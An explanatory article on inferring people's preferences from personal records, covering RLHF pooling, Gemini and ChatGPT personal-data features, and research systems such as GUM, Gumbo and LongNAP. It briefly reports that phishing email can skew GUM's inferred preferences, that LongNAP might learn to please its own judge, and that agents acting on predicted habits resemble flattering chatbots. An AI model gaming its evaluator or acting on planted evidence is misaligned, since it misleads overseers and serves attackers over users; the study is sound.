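# Inferring a person's preferences from their own behavioural and physiological records

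## What is inferred, and from which records

Preference inference means working out what somebody wants from evidence other than a direct answer. Economists have done it with purchases since the 1930s, and recommender systems do it with clicks. AI assistants can now draw on much more about a single person, including email, photographs, search history and, in some products, sleep and heart rate. A *personal record* is a collection of such data, gathered over time from one person's behaviour, body or brain. An *inferred preference* is one that a system attributes to the person from this record, without asking.

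### One decision at 11 p.m.

In this example, whose details and figures are invented, a teacher named Ruth has an AI assistant that screens her calls. Her brother rings at 11 p.m. on a Tuesday, and the assistant can put the call through or hold it until 7 a.m.

Her calendar has a staff meeting at 7.30 the next morning, which is a reason to hold the call. Her phone log is a reason to put it through, because she was on the phone after eleven on 26 of the last 30 nights and answered nearly every call. Her watch gives a heart rate of 88, which is high for her at that hour, so she is probably awake, but a good film or a quarrel could produce the same figure. In March she typed an instruction into the assistant's settings to allow no calls after ten unless it's an emergency.

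These four are evidence about different things, so they shouldn't be averaged as if they were noisy readings of one quantity, "what Ruth wants".

*Behaviour* is what Ruth does, with no claim about why. A system could correctly predict every night for a year that she will pick up, without any information about whether she is glad to.

*Revealed preference* adds the claim that a person's choices show how they rank their options. In the simplest version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person ranks X at least as high as Y if they pick X from some set of options that also contains Y. Ruth could have let the phone ring, so by this rule she ranks answering at least as high as ignoring. The rule assumes that she chose, and often people don't. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) describes four companies that changed their retirement plans from opt-in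 to automatic enrolment. Six months after hiring, 25% to 43% of staff were enrolled under opt-in and 86% to 96% under automatic enrolment. Anyone inferring preferences from enrolment would have to conclude that the desire to save changed with the default. Ruth's phone likewise rings at eleven because the manufacturer made ringing the default.

*Stated preference* is what a person reports in words, such as in a survey or written instructions. Ruth meant her March note, unlike her phone log, as guidance, but she wrote it before her father fell ill. Economists have traditionally dismissed such reports as mere talk. Beshears and colleagues would neither ignore them nor take them at face value. They cite a 2002 government report in which 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and about 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year before starting again. A record of these smokers'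 cigarette purchases would show their behaviour accurately but would be a poor guide to what they were trying to do.

A standard model shows how one person can produce both the note and the log without being confused. Suppose that putting the phone away at eleven loses Ruth 4 units of enjoyment and gains her 6 units of feeling rested the next day, and that she gives everything after the present moment half weight. In the afternoon both the loss and the gain lie ahead, so the plan is worth −½(4) + ½(6) = +1, and she resolves to do it. At eleven the loss is immediate and only the gain is halved, so the plan is worth −4 + ½(6) = −1, and she keeps the phone. The next afternoon she makes the same resolution again. Beshears and colleagues, who give this arithmetic, conclude that choices can't be a reliable guide in such a case, since the person has two competing sets of revealed preferences. Deciding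 which set counts takes a further assumption, which more phone logs can't supply.

*Endorsed preference* is what Ruth would stand by after reflection and with the relevant information. It is close to what philosophers call "ideally considered" preferences, the ones a person would have after thorough deliberation if they were fully informed, calm, and made no reasoning mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to work out what these would be. Ruth might endorse neither her habit nor her rule. Perhaps she would want her brother let in and everyone else kept out while their father is in hospital, but her records don't state this preference.

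*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes. Some views define it by material conditions such as food, shelter and healthcare, others by satisfied wishes, and others by a state of mind such as happiness. Even a preference that someone endorses can conflict with her welfare. Ruth may be better off asleep and still want, on full reflection, to take the call, because she cares about her brother. More generally, people choose out of concern for others, principle and tradition, so a definition of preference based closely on choice can't also closely match the chooser's own good.

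### How a model learns from many people

Most chatbots are trained using a *population model*, a preference model trained on many people's data and applied to everyone alike. The usual procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers show paid raters a prompt with two responses and ask which is better. From many thousands of their answers, developers fit a *reward function*, which scores each response by how much people want it. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses.

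The link between the numbers and the raters' choices is an assumption about noisy choice. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) set out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, the common version makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × its expected utility), where β runs from zero (random choice) upwards (ever more reliable choice of the best). With two options and β set to 1, this becomes the Bradley-Terry model:

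P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The model's prediction depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Suppose raters see Ruth's situation as a prompt, with response A holding the call until seven and response B putting it through. If the current reward function gives A 1.2 and B 0.4, the gap is 0.8 and the model predicts that a rater will pick A with probability 1/(1 + e^−0.8), about 0.69. If the next rater picks A, training widens the gap in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model gave B. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap in proportion to 0.69. If 69 of 100 raters choose A, these changes cancel at a gap of ln(69/31), about 0.8, and the fit settles there.

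Suppose only two people supply the data. Ruth's gap is +2, so she picks A 88% of the time. Daniel, whose daughter is travelling abroad, has a gap of −2 and picks A 12% of the time. If they supply equal numbers of answers, A wins half of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted gap is ln(50/50) = 0. The fitted function scores the responses equally, even though both people have strong preferences. An assistant that chooses at random on that basis gives each of them the unwanted treatment half the time. Splitting the difference between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. does not help either, because it means calling at 3 a.m.

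The result is worse when the pool is uneven. With six Daniels for every four Ruths, A wins about 42% of comparisons and the fitted gap is roughly −0.3, a slight lean against A. But training rewards whichever response scores higher, so a model trained hard enough puts the call through for everybody, including the four in ten who would have rejected that response 88% of the time. Developers usually soften this effect by adding a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that pooling raters in this way amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule in which an option earns points for each alternative a voter ranks it above.

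Raters' judgements also differ from their own preferences. Raters judge whether a response is helpful, truthful or harmless, and, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out, this means assessing how well it meets a criterion. Papers often give little information about who the raters are. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning models with human values and found that only 29 gave the number of raters, which was usually under a hundred.

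### The kinds of record

Learning about Ruth herself requires data from her. The table lists deliberate statements first, for comparison, followed by the main kinds of personal record. The rates are typical orders of magnitude.

| Source | What it captures | How often | Distance from a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, ratings | What the person reports wanting | Now and then | Shortest, but goes stale and covers only what the person foresaw |
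| Purchases, bookings | A choice that cost something | Weekly or so | Short, if the person was buying for themselves |
| Email, calendar, photos | Plans, places, company | Daily | Moderate: events without the reasons for them |
| Screen, search and phone logs | Taps, queries, time spent | Every few seconds of use | Long: wanting mixed with habit, defaults and boredom |
| Gaze, response times | Where the eyes rest, how long a choice takes | Gaze many times a second; one time per choice | Long: attention or difficulty, which liking only partly explains |
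| Heart rate, sleep | Arousal and rest | Seconds to minutes; nightly | Very long: delight and dread can look alike |
| Brain signals | Electrical activity at the scalp | Hundreds of times a second | Very long: a reaction to an event, with no ranking attached |

In general, the faster a source produces data, the less directly the data show a preference. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same trade-off from an engineering perspective. Explicit statements are precise but sparse, because people are reluctant to state their preferences, can't put them into words, or don't know them. Implicit signals are plentiful but noisy and inconsistent. Learning from judgements that a person gives deliberately is called *active* personalisation, and learning from data collected without their input is called *passive* personalisation.

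### What assistants read in late 2026

The broadest consumer system with published details is Google's Personal Intelligence, an opt-in feature of the Gemini assistant. Google lists the sources it can use: Gmail, Calendar and Drive; Google Photos; saved activity from Search, Maps and Shopping; and YouTube history. It began in January 2026 as a test for paying subscribers in the United States. By October, according to Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos*, Google was extending it to Android Auto drivers worldwide, except in the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria. In November, Google released a free update for hundreds of millions of people in six countries. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you* describes the assistant phoning car dealerships, booking a service in a free slot in the user's calendar, and paying for purchases under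 a spending cap, so a wrong inference can now cost the user money.

In *Building Personal Intelligence*, Google's account of the mechanism, Venkatachary (2026) explains that a person's emails and photos are orders of magnitude too large for the model to take in at once, even with room for a million tokens (word fragments). So the model searches the records when a request comes in, and the system puts the relevant pieces into the model's working context. When a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, the model looks up the booking and also past reservations, to infer what the user likes. The account doesn't describe fitting a reward function for each user, and the inferred preference may last only for that answer.

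Some of the errors that Google lists are factual, such as a misread deadline or a missed divorce. In others, the assistant mistakes behaviour for preference. It suggests heavy-metal concerts because of a receipt for tickets that the user bought for a brother, or recommends the sequel to a book that the user ordered and returned the next day. In the best example, from Woodward (2026), *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, the assistant infers from hundreds of photos at a golf course that a man loves golf, when he is there because he loves his son, who plays. Users can correct such errors by stating a preference ("I don't like golf"), although Venkatachary admits that the system sometimes misses corrections too.

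OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature that lets the chatbot read bodily data from Apple Health, along with medical records. The feature opened to adults in the United States that July. The company's help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, adds Health Connect, the Android equivalent of Apple Health. Apple's permission screen lets users share only their heart rate, according to iDrop News's *OpenAI Beats Apple to the Punch with 'ChatGPT Health'*. The stated purpose is to help people understand their health, but some uses also involve preferences. For example, OpenAI suggests that ChatGPT take a dietary restriction into account when choosing a restaurant. Neither OpenAI nor Google lists gaze or brain signals as a source. Of Ruth's evidence, Gemini could therefore read the calendar and the note, and ChatGPT could read the heart rate, but neither company lists the log of her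 late-night calls.

### Whether preferences are the right target

The two-person example gives the plainest reason for wanting a model of each person. Guan and colleagues describe the standard training target as an average over everyone's preferences, and they link it to lower satisfaction and systematic bias against minorities. A bioethicist asking about gene editing wants technical detail and error rates, while a lay reader wants a plain account, and both answers can be honest and harmless. Guan and colleagues would let personal preference decide only within limits set by values that apply to everyone. There is also a practical reason. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, observes that people can't direct a fast system continuously, so it needs sound defaults for moments without instructions, and behaviour is evidence it already has. Ruth's case is extreme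 because asking her whether she minds an interruption interrupts her.

One objection is that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, however well a system learns them, and Gabriel gives three grounds for it. People prefer some things that harm them, for instance through ignorance or addiction. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And their preferences adapt to their circumstances, so someone with few opportunities may come to want little. There is also the technical problem that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. Aiming at what the person would want if rational and informed removes some errors, but somebody must then choose the corrections, and a fully informed person can still want to do harm.

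Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and deny that preferences are basic. They argue that people build preferences from values and reasons, often on the spot, and that sometimes two options are not comparable. Scoring each outcome with a single number works for groceries or travel plans, where people readily trade cost against quality, but is misleading for a whole life. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with a system helps form the preferences that the system then satisfies. An assistant that puts every late call through may lead its user to expect late calls, and it would then score perfectly on a measure of satisfied preferences.

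Smart and colleagues found that 82% of the 94 papers they reviewed used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 79% never defined values. The first figure partly reflects the sampling, because they started from four well-known papers, most of them on learning from human feedback, and collected work up to 2024 that cited them. The second is unreliable because annotators agreed on whether a paper defined value only about 75% of the time, which is not far above chance once corrected. The practice is surely widespread, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

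*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that a reward function need not encode revealed preferences. It can equally represent instructions, informed preferences or well-being, depending on how developers learn it. Part of the objection then applies to the data and the learning method rather than the format. The objection to the format still holds where options are incomparable, because a single number ranks them anyway.

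Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead training an assistant to meet the standards of a good assistant, which include respecting a person's values and not pretending to be certain of them. Such a system would still have to learn what each user prefers, but it would treat its model of the user as evidence rather than as the goal. In Ruth's case, it would treat the phone log as a sign that she is awake and her note as the rule she set. A good human secretary would probably hold the first call, put the brother through if he rang straight back, and ask her at breakfast whether the rule still stood.

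## Turning activity logs into a model of a person

Before a month of taps and screenshots from Ruth's phone can count as evidence about her, a program has to turn them into statements such as "Ruth takes late calls from her brother", with a confidence level for each. Since 2025, researchers have built systems that write such statements, and others that focus on predicting what the person will do next.

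### From a screenshot to a sentence

In *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe a system called a General User Model, or GUM. It takes in anything a large AI model can read, mainly screenshots, and writes a growing list of *propositions*, which are short statements about the user's behaviour, knowledge, beliefs or preferences. Each has a confidence score.

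The process starts with *observations* of the user's activity. Whenever the user clicks or types, a program captures the screen, and a vision-language model (a language model that also reads images) transcribes what is on it and describes what the user is doing. A second program collects notifications. The designers treat these transcripts as factual records and everything produced later as inference.

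A privacy audit based on Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity then filters the observations. The theory holds that sharing information is acceptable when it fits the norms of the setting. The language model answers five questions about each observation: whether the user is disclosing anything new, what type of data it is, whom it concerns, who would receive it, and whether the observation should go through. In one example, a professor types a banking password. Earlier propositions record that the professor is careful with credentials and discusses money only with a spouse, so the audit blocks the observation. The audit also infers preferences, because it uses what the professor has shared before to work out what the professor wants kept private.

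If an observation passes, a language model briefly explains how it relates to the user, writes a proposition, and rates from 1 to 10 how much evidence supports that proposition. The prompt instructs the model to be cautious, since the user may have only glanced at an application on the screen, and to reserve ratings of 8 and above for explicit, direct evidence. The confidence score is the rating divided by ten.

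The system next searches for older propositions that share words with the new one. It ranks old entries and near-duplicates lower, and the language model sorts the results into identical, similar and unrelated. When a proposition is similar, the model uses the old and new propositions, and the observations behind them, to write a revised version with a new confidence score. The system keeps propositions whose confidence falls to zero but leaves them out of searches. Users can read, edit and delete any proposition.

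### One proposition through a revision

The GUM paper gives an example involving its first author, who watches ice cream videos instead of writing. From screenshots that alternated between a document editor and YouTube, the system inferred that the user periodically views ice cream recipes while writing, with confidence 6 out of 10. It later inferred, also with confidence 6, that the user had messaged ice cream recipes to a colleague during a meeting. The system's search matched the two propositions, and its revision step merged them into "User is regularly distracted by ice cream recipes", with confidence 10.

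In that step, the confidence rose to the maximum because of one message, although the prompt reserves such scores for direct evidence. The step also turned a description of behaviour into a judgement. Calling someone distracted assumes that they would rather be doing the other thing, which neither observation shows. In this case the author confirms the habit. The same system also generated the proposition that its user enjoys eating ice cream more than their Ph.D., although nobody had offered the user a choice between the two.

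Each proposition also has a *decay score*, which should make passing facts fade faster than lasting ones. When the system searches, it multiplies a proposition's relevance by exp(−2 × decay score × age in days), so a higher score means faster fading. The examples in the paper don't fit this formula. Shaikh and colleagues describe "Author is a Ph.D. student" as slow to decay but give it a score of 1.0, and they describe debugging a memory leak as transient but give it 0.6. The table applies the formula to these scores and to the three from the ice cream example, which are divided by ten to put them on the same scale.

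| Proposition | Decay score | Weight after 1 day | Weight after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a Ph.D. student | 1.0 | 0.14 | 0.0000008 |
| Is debugging a memory leak | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.0002 |
| Periodically views recipes while writing | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.004 |
| Messaged recipes during a meeting | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Is regularly distracted by recipes | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.25 |

Under the formula, the fact that the user is a student decays faster than this week's bug. Replacing the score with one minus the score would fix the first two rows, but the settled ice cream habit would then decay fastest of the three recipe propositions, so neither reading fits every example. A separate prompt, for rating suggestions to the user, uses 10 to mean lasting usefulness, which is again the opposite of the formula. This may only be an error in the write-up. But a system that applied the scale backwards would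 lose a person's stable preferences before their errands, and the published tests can't show whether this happened because they don't include a run with decay switched off.

### What people thought of their own models

Eighteen people, most of them from a university, each ran their last 200 emails through GUM in order. Each then judged thirty propositions, ten from the full system and ten from each of two reduced versions. They marked 76% of the full system's propositions as accurate, compared with 73% for the version without retrieval and 74% for the version without retrieval or revision, so these components made no detectable difference to rated accuracy. In side-by-side comparisons, however, participants preferred the full system's propositions 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the version without retrieval and 42% for the version without either component.

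The larger effect was on confidence, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct proposition, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The full GUM system scored 0.17 and the version without retrieval scored 0.36. Giving every proposition a confidence of 0.5 would score 0.25, and giving every proposition 0.76, the overall accuracy, would score about 0.18 (0.76 × 0.24). The full system was therefore only slightly better than a constant 0.76, and the version without retrieval was worse than a constant 0.5. Most of the error came from too little confidence in true statements, which Shaikh and colleagues regard as the safer kind of error. Participants marked every proposition at confidence 10 as correct, but there can't have been many, since the 180 propositions were spread over ten levels.

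Accuracy here also covers much more than preferences. For example, participants marked as correct the proposition that someone is annoyed by notifications from Academia.edu, which is a preference of sorts, and the proposition that someone is aware that investments can lose money, which is true of nearly everyone with an investment account. A statement that bland is easy to agree with. One participant recommended the system as a replacement for zodiac signs and personality types.

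Some errors came from assuming that a person's inbox represented their whole life. A GUM might overemphasize one hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said the emails in the account weren't representative. In the worst case, the system treated a phishing email as evidence of the recipient's interests and assigned the result fairly high confidence. Anyone who can email a person can therefore influence that person's inferred preferences, and an assistant that acts on those preferences would serve the sender's interests. Shaikh and colleagues suggest using filters like those for spam and asking the user to confirm anything out of character.

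The phishing case came up because participants could flag propositions that violated their privacy. They flagged 7 of the 180 propositions from the full system, about 4%. Three of the flags came from the person with the phishing email and two from someone surprised to see friends' names. The rate per proposition is low, but a system running all day produces hundreds of them. A participant in a later trial found a more basic problem with the audit, which had allowed inferences on sensitive topics because the participant had discussed them with other people. Telling a friend something doesn't imply wanting software to record it, and the participant wanted a stricter standard than their past behaviour implied.

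### Deciding when to interrupt

To find out whether the propositions are useful, the researchers built an assistant on top of them, called Gumbo, which offers suggestions without a request. For each suggestion the language model estimates the probability P that the user will value it. It also rates, from 1 to 10, the benefit B of helping, the cost C₁ of an unwanted interruption and the cost C₂ of staying silent when help was needed. Gumbo interrupts when the expected value of doing so is higher:

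P × B − (1 − P) × C₁ > −P × C₂

This is the same as requiring that P exceed C₁ / (B + C₁ + C₂). The threshold depends heavily on what the search retrieves, as some invented ratings for Ruth's late call show. If the search finds emails about her father's hospital stay, the model might rate the benefit of putting the call through (B) at 7, the harm of an unwanted ring (C₁) at 6 and the harm of a missed call (C₂) at 9. The threshold is then 6/22, or 27%, so the phone can ring even if she probably doesn't want it to. If the search finds only her early meeting, ratings of 3, 6 and 2 give a threshold of 55%. A language model guesses every number in the calculation, including the probability.

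When all three ratings are equal, the threshold is one third, so the rule lets through many suggestions that are more likely to be unwanted than wanted. So many came through that the researchers capped them at one a minute. They attribute the excess to the rule judging each suggestion separately, even though a tenth interruption is worse than a first.

Five people ran Gumbo on their own computers for five days, and on the first day it only collected data. All of them knew the researchers directly or through an acquaintance, and one said that a stranger could never have persuaded them to install it. Participants judged 79% of sampled propositions accurate, but Gumbo's confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.28, worse than assigning 50% to every proposition. They rated a quarter of the suggestions 6 or 7 out of 7, and another fifth were on the right track but failed when Gumbo tried to carry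 them out. The best suggestion was a moving plan that drew on a participant's budget, roommate and moving date, partly from conversations that weren't in English. Two participants asked to keep the system. These results are encouraging for a prototype, but we can't tell from five people who already trusted its makers how the public would respond.

### Predicting the next two minutes

A proposition such as "is unhappy with their job" is hard to check because the only test is to ask the person. Next-action prediction avoids this problem because the system can compare its prediction with what the person does next. Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, trained a model called LongNAP in this way on the phone use of 20 people over four weeks in spring 2021. The data comprised 1.9 million screenshots and about 1,800 hours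 of screen time.

Screenshots don't label the actions they show, so the researchers built a labelling program, NAPsack. It keeps only the frames in which something happens, splits the sequence into chunks of 60, and uses a vision-language model to describe each action. In a trial on three ten-minute computer sessions, these descriptions scored 0.70 out of 1 for similarity to human labels with click and keystroke data, and 0.60 without it. The phone data had no record of taps or keystrokes, so the labels that LongNAP learned from would probably have scored closer to 0.60. NAPsack also reduced storage from 295 to 76 megabytes.

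LongNAP reads a person's last 16 actions and predicts the next eight. Suppose a researcher has just opened harsh reviews of their paper. The model first writes a brief note reasoning that the researcher has received reviews and may revise the paper. It uses this note to search its stored earlier reasoning about the researcher. The search might return notes that the researcher procrastinates on writing, prefers the messaging service Slack and delegates work to coauthors. The model then reasons again using these notes and predicts that the researcher will scroll through the experiment dashboard, open Slack and message the coauthors.

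During training, the system makes four attempts at each point to predict what the person will do next. Another language model compares each prediction with what the person did over the next few minutes and scores the similarity from 0 to 1, so nobody has to label the data. Training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely, and the system saves the reasoning behind the best one to memory.

The researchers trained one LongNAP model per person on two weeks of data and tested it on the fourth week. The average similarity score was 0.38, which was 79% higher than the 0.21 the same base model got after ordinary fine-tuning on the person's actions. It was also 39% higher than the 0.27 from the best alternative, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with examples retrieved from the person's history. In a smaller test on five of the users, removing the reasoning lowered LongNAP's score to 0.30 and removing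 retrieval lowered it to 0.32. When the researchers trained one model on ten people and tested it on five others, the lead over Gemini shrank to 13%.

A score of 0.5 means roughly that the person did the same things with some details or the order wrong. LongNAP reached that score with 17.1% of its predictions, and with 25.9% in the tenth of cases where 20 sampled predictions agreed best with one another. One in six is impressive given how many things a person might do next on a phone, but it's a poor basis for acting without asking. The predictions also look only a short way ahead, since each labelled action covers about 15 seconds and eight of them cover about two minutes of screen time.

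The same kind of language-model judge supplied both the training reward and the test score, so LongNAP could have learned to produce whatever that judge scores highly. To check, two of the researchers compared 300 pairs of predictions themselves, and they preferred LongNAP's prediction in 79% of the comparisons that included it. LongNAP is also a small model, and the researchers cut its training short to save money, so a larger model trained for longer would probably score higher.

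Predictability varied a great deal from person to person. One of the two highest scores, 0.46, belonged to a user who did almost nothing on the phone except fill in online surveys. The memory notes about this person describe "habitual and possibly patterned" survey completion. They don't record whether the person likes surveys, needs the money or would rather stop filling them in. That information wasn't needed to predict the next action, which is the same in every case.

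### Carrying a summary to another task

Apps might share what they learn about a person if it were in plain language. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes AlignXplore+, a model trained to read a person's history of choices and summarise their preferences, updating the summary as new choices arrive. Each entry in the history pairs something the person preferred with something they passed over. In training, a separate model is given only the summary, and the reward is the probability it assigns to the person's actual choice on another occasion. The reward for an early summary is higher if later updates built on it also predict well.

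AlignXplore+ averaged 75.1% over nine tests, against 66.1% for its predecessor, AlignXplore. The base model scored 72.1% with no extra training, only a prompt to write a summary, so the training added three percentage points. The summaries also lose information. In predicting which film a person would pick, a competing model that read the raw history was right 98% of the time, against 76% for AlignXplore+. AlignXplore+ did better at predicting which style of chatbot answer a person would prefer, scoring 86% against the other model's 70%.

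Liu and colleagues tested whether a summary of someone's preferences in one task could predict their choices in another. Summaries written from people's choices between conversational responses predicted news clicks correctly 74.9% of the time, but summaries of news clicks predicted the preferred response only 51.1% of the time, where chance is 50%. The researchers had to assemble the matching histories from existing datasets, so the exact figures may not hold for real people. The asymmetry still makes sense, because a click on a headline shows what caught someone's attention but little about how they want to be spoken to.

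*POPI* (2025) also trains a model to write preference summaries, and its results similarly suggest that better summarising can't recover a preference missing from the record. On data from a forum-discussion benchmark, the system significantly outperformed an unpersonalised model only on the set where users' signals carried the most information about their preferences. Its accuracy on the other two sets stayed within one percentage point of 50%.

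### Testing on invented people

Real phone logs are private, and few come with a reliable description of their owner. Researchers therefore often test on synthetic personas, which are invented people whose logs a language model writes. *LogToPersona* (Alajrami, Bohdal and colleagues, 2026) uses them to test how much a system can infer from a single day of phone use. A language model first invented each persona's age, job, sleep, spending, exercise, relationships, apps and worries. It then planned a day for that persona and wrote a matching 24-hour phone log. The dataset contains 1,600 pairs of personas and logs, and the task is to infer the persona from the log.

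Nine freely available models scored between 69 and 77 out of 100 with the full log. Alajrami and colleagues, who work at Samsung, want to run the inference on the phone itself so that the log never leaves it. The main obstacle is memory. A day's log is about 30,000 tokens, and one small model needs 4.1 gigabytes to hold that much text in working memory, nearly twice the size of the compressed model. Deleting entries that closely resemble earlier ones shortened the log by 61% and lowered no model's score by more than 0.4 points. Deleting half the entries at random lowered the same small model's score by nearly eight points.

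The deletion result deserves some suspicion. The filter may leave much the same entry whether a person opens a running app once or every morning at six, yet repetition is a large part of what distinguishes a habit from an accident. The researchers acknowledge this loss. It hardly affected the scores, perhaps because each trait appears plainly at least once in the invented logs, which may not be true of real ones. The scores are also hard to interpret. Free-text answers earn partial credit for similarity, and descriptions of any two people's weekday routines resemble each other. Without a comparison score for guesses made with no log, nobody can tell how much of a score of 75 comes from the evidence.

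In *LUNAR*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) tried to make invented people more realistic. They had a language model write new histories that followed the weekly, daily and single-record patterns in anonymised logs from a large commercial service platform. The result is 150 users with 12 weeks of activity each, covering clothing, food, housing and travel, and 300 questions that such users might ask an assistant. The researchers compared the invented logs with real ones using a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. In the timing of behaviour, the invented logs differed from real ones by 0.060, the same as real logs differed from each other. In amounts, the difference was 0.105, compared with 0.037 between real logs and 0.330 for logs invented without the real patterns.

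Models didn't always make good use of the records they were given. With the full history, the best of 19 models scored 3.90 out of 5 for personalised answers. Giving the models only the relevant records raised every score, but the highest was still only 4.07. Most questions needed evidence from more than one part of life. A dinner recommendation, for example, may depend on both where somebody eats and how they travel. On these questions, the strongest model's score fell from 4.14 to 3.11 when it was given records from only one part.

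Searching the original records scored 0.21 points higher on average than searching a memory of condensed facts. That favours designs like Google's Personal Intelligence, which searches the emails and photos themselves, over systems that rely on short propositions alone. GUM keeps the original observations attached to its propositions, which should help. Better personalisation also tended to come with worse privacy. The judge, again a language model, marked answers down for quoting exact times and places or for drawing conclusions about the user's personality. Six models still did reasonably well on both personalisation and privacy.

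Invented people are useful for some tests because their traits are known exactly, nobody's privacy is harmed, and every system faces the same evidence. A model that can't find a fact planted in an invented log, or can't combine two such facts, is unlikely to do better with a real log. LUNAR and LogToPersona can show these failures and compare memory use and search methods.

Synthetic logs can't establish that real logs reveal what people want. In LogToPersona, the traits came first and were used to generate the behaviour, so the link between them was built in. The language model that reads the log may also succeed because it shares the writer's assumptions about, say, how a marine biologist in Busan spends a Tuesday. The researchers regenerated samples in which the persona contradicted itself or disagreed with the log. This could have removed people like Ruth, whose log is full of calls after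 ten despite her rule against them, and whose preferences are difficult to infer for that reason.

In LUNAR, a language model decided which records should change an answer, and sometimes wrote the records to fit. Human annotators agreed with the automatic judge's rankings about 77% of the time, but they were also judging for fictional users. A high score means that an answer used the evidence as the rubric expected, but doesn't show whether a real user would like it.

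### Correct predictions of unwanted acts

LongNAP is rewarded when the person does what it predicted, regardless of how they feel about having done it. If someone habitually puts off work, the model is rewarded for correctly predicting that they will do it again. Shaikh and colleagues raise this problem and compare it to filter bubbles on social media and chatbots that flatter their users. It becomes more serious when software acts on the predictions. They have released a demonstration, SleepWalk, in which an agent operates a computer to carry out the actions LongNAP predicts. If such an agent opens a video site because the person usually does so at that hour, the log records another visit. Unless the developers separate the agent's actions from the person's, the next round of training will count that visit as a correct prediction.

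What a person is likely to do can be far from what they want to do. In the five-person Gumbo trial, one participant had kept a podcast recommended by their adviser at the top of their to-do list for a very long time. Given that record, a next-action predictor would have scored better by predicting that the participant wouldn't listen on any given day. Gumbo instead suggested the podcast and wrote an outline linking it to the participant's research. The links were worthless, but the suggestion got the participant to listen, and they became absorbed and kept working for hours.

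The other participant was arranging a honeymoon. Their GUM contained a proposition that they enjoy planning travel, so Gumbo offered a few ideas and left the schedule to them. The participant was pleased, because they wanted to plan the trip themselves. An agent acting only on the prediction that they would spend time planning the trip would have planned it for them, even though the prediction was accurate.

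## Why behaviour does not settle what a person prefers

*Inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behaviour that scores highly on a given reward function. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem formally in 2000, and engineers have since used the method to train robots on tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to describe. A robot's designers can accept any reward function that makes the robot perform well. Inferring a particular person's preferences is harder, because two reward functions can predict the same behaviour and call for opposite kinds of help.

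### What a choice frequency measures

The method needs an assumption about how wants turn into acts, and the usual one is the noisy-choice model familiar from chatbot training:

P(a) ∝ exp(β R(a))

Here R(a) is the reward of option a, including any expected later rewards, and β is again the reliability of the person's choices.

Suppose Ruth's log shows her scrolling at midnight on 22 of 30 nights, or 73%, and asleep on the other eight. With two options, the model gives 73% when β times the gap in reward is about 1. We can estimate this product from the log, but not β or the gap separately. Ruth could have a weak preference that she follows consistently (β = 10, gap = 0.1) or a strong preference that she acts on erratically (β = 0.1, gap = 10).

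This makes no difference when ranking two options, since multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. It matters when an assistant weighs scrolling against something else, or compares choices that Ruth made in different states. She is probably more erratic at midnight than at noon, so the same 73% would mean a stronger preference at midnight. Response times may help to separate how strong her preference is from how erratic she is, because close decisions tend to take longer.

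The log doesn't even determine which option the person prefers. A β of −1 and a gap of −1 also give 73%, and they describe someone who prefers sleep but tends to pick the option she likes less. Modellers exclude this case by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible rule but doesn't come from the data.

### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person by a *policy* π, which lists what the person does in every possible situation, and a reward function R. A *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, biases and lapses. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π. The observer has the complete policy, which is more than any phone log could supply, and must find the right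 pair.

The first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. If an assistant has to act on behaviour alone, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible loss under at least one possible reward function.

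Results of this kind usually lose their force once the observer favours simple explanations. To find out whether that works here, Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running p on R yields π, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd pairs come close to that minimum, because a program for π needs only a few more lines to produce any of them:

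- The planner ignores its input, and every reward is zero. Ruth wants nothing and does what she does anyway.
- The planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever Ruth in fact does and 0 for anything else. She is perfectly rational and wants everything she does, including her typing errors.
- The planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever Ruth does and 0 for anything else. She unfailingly does what she likes least.

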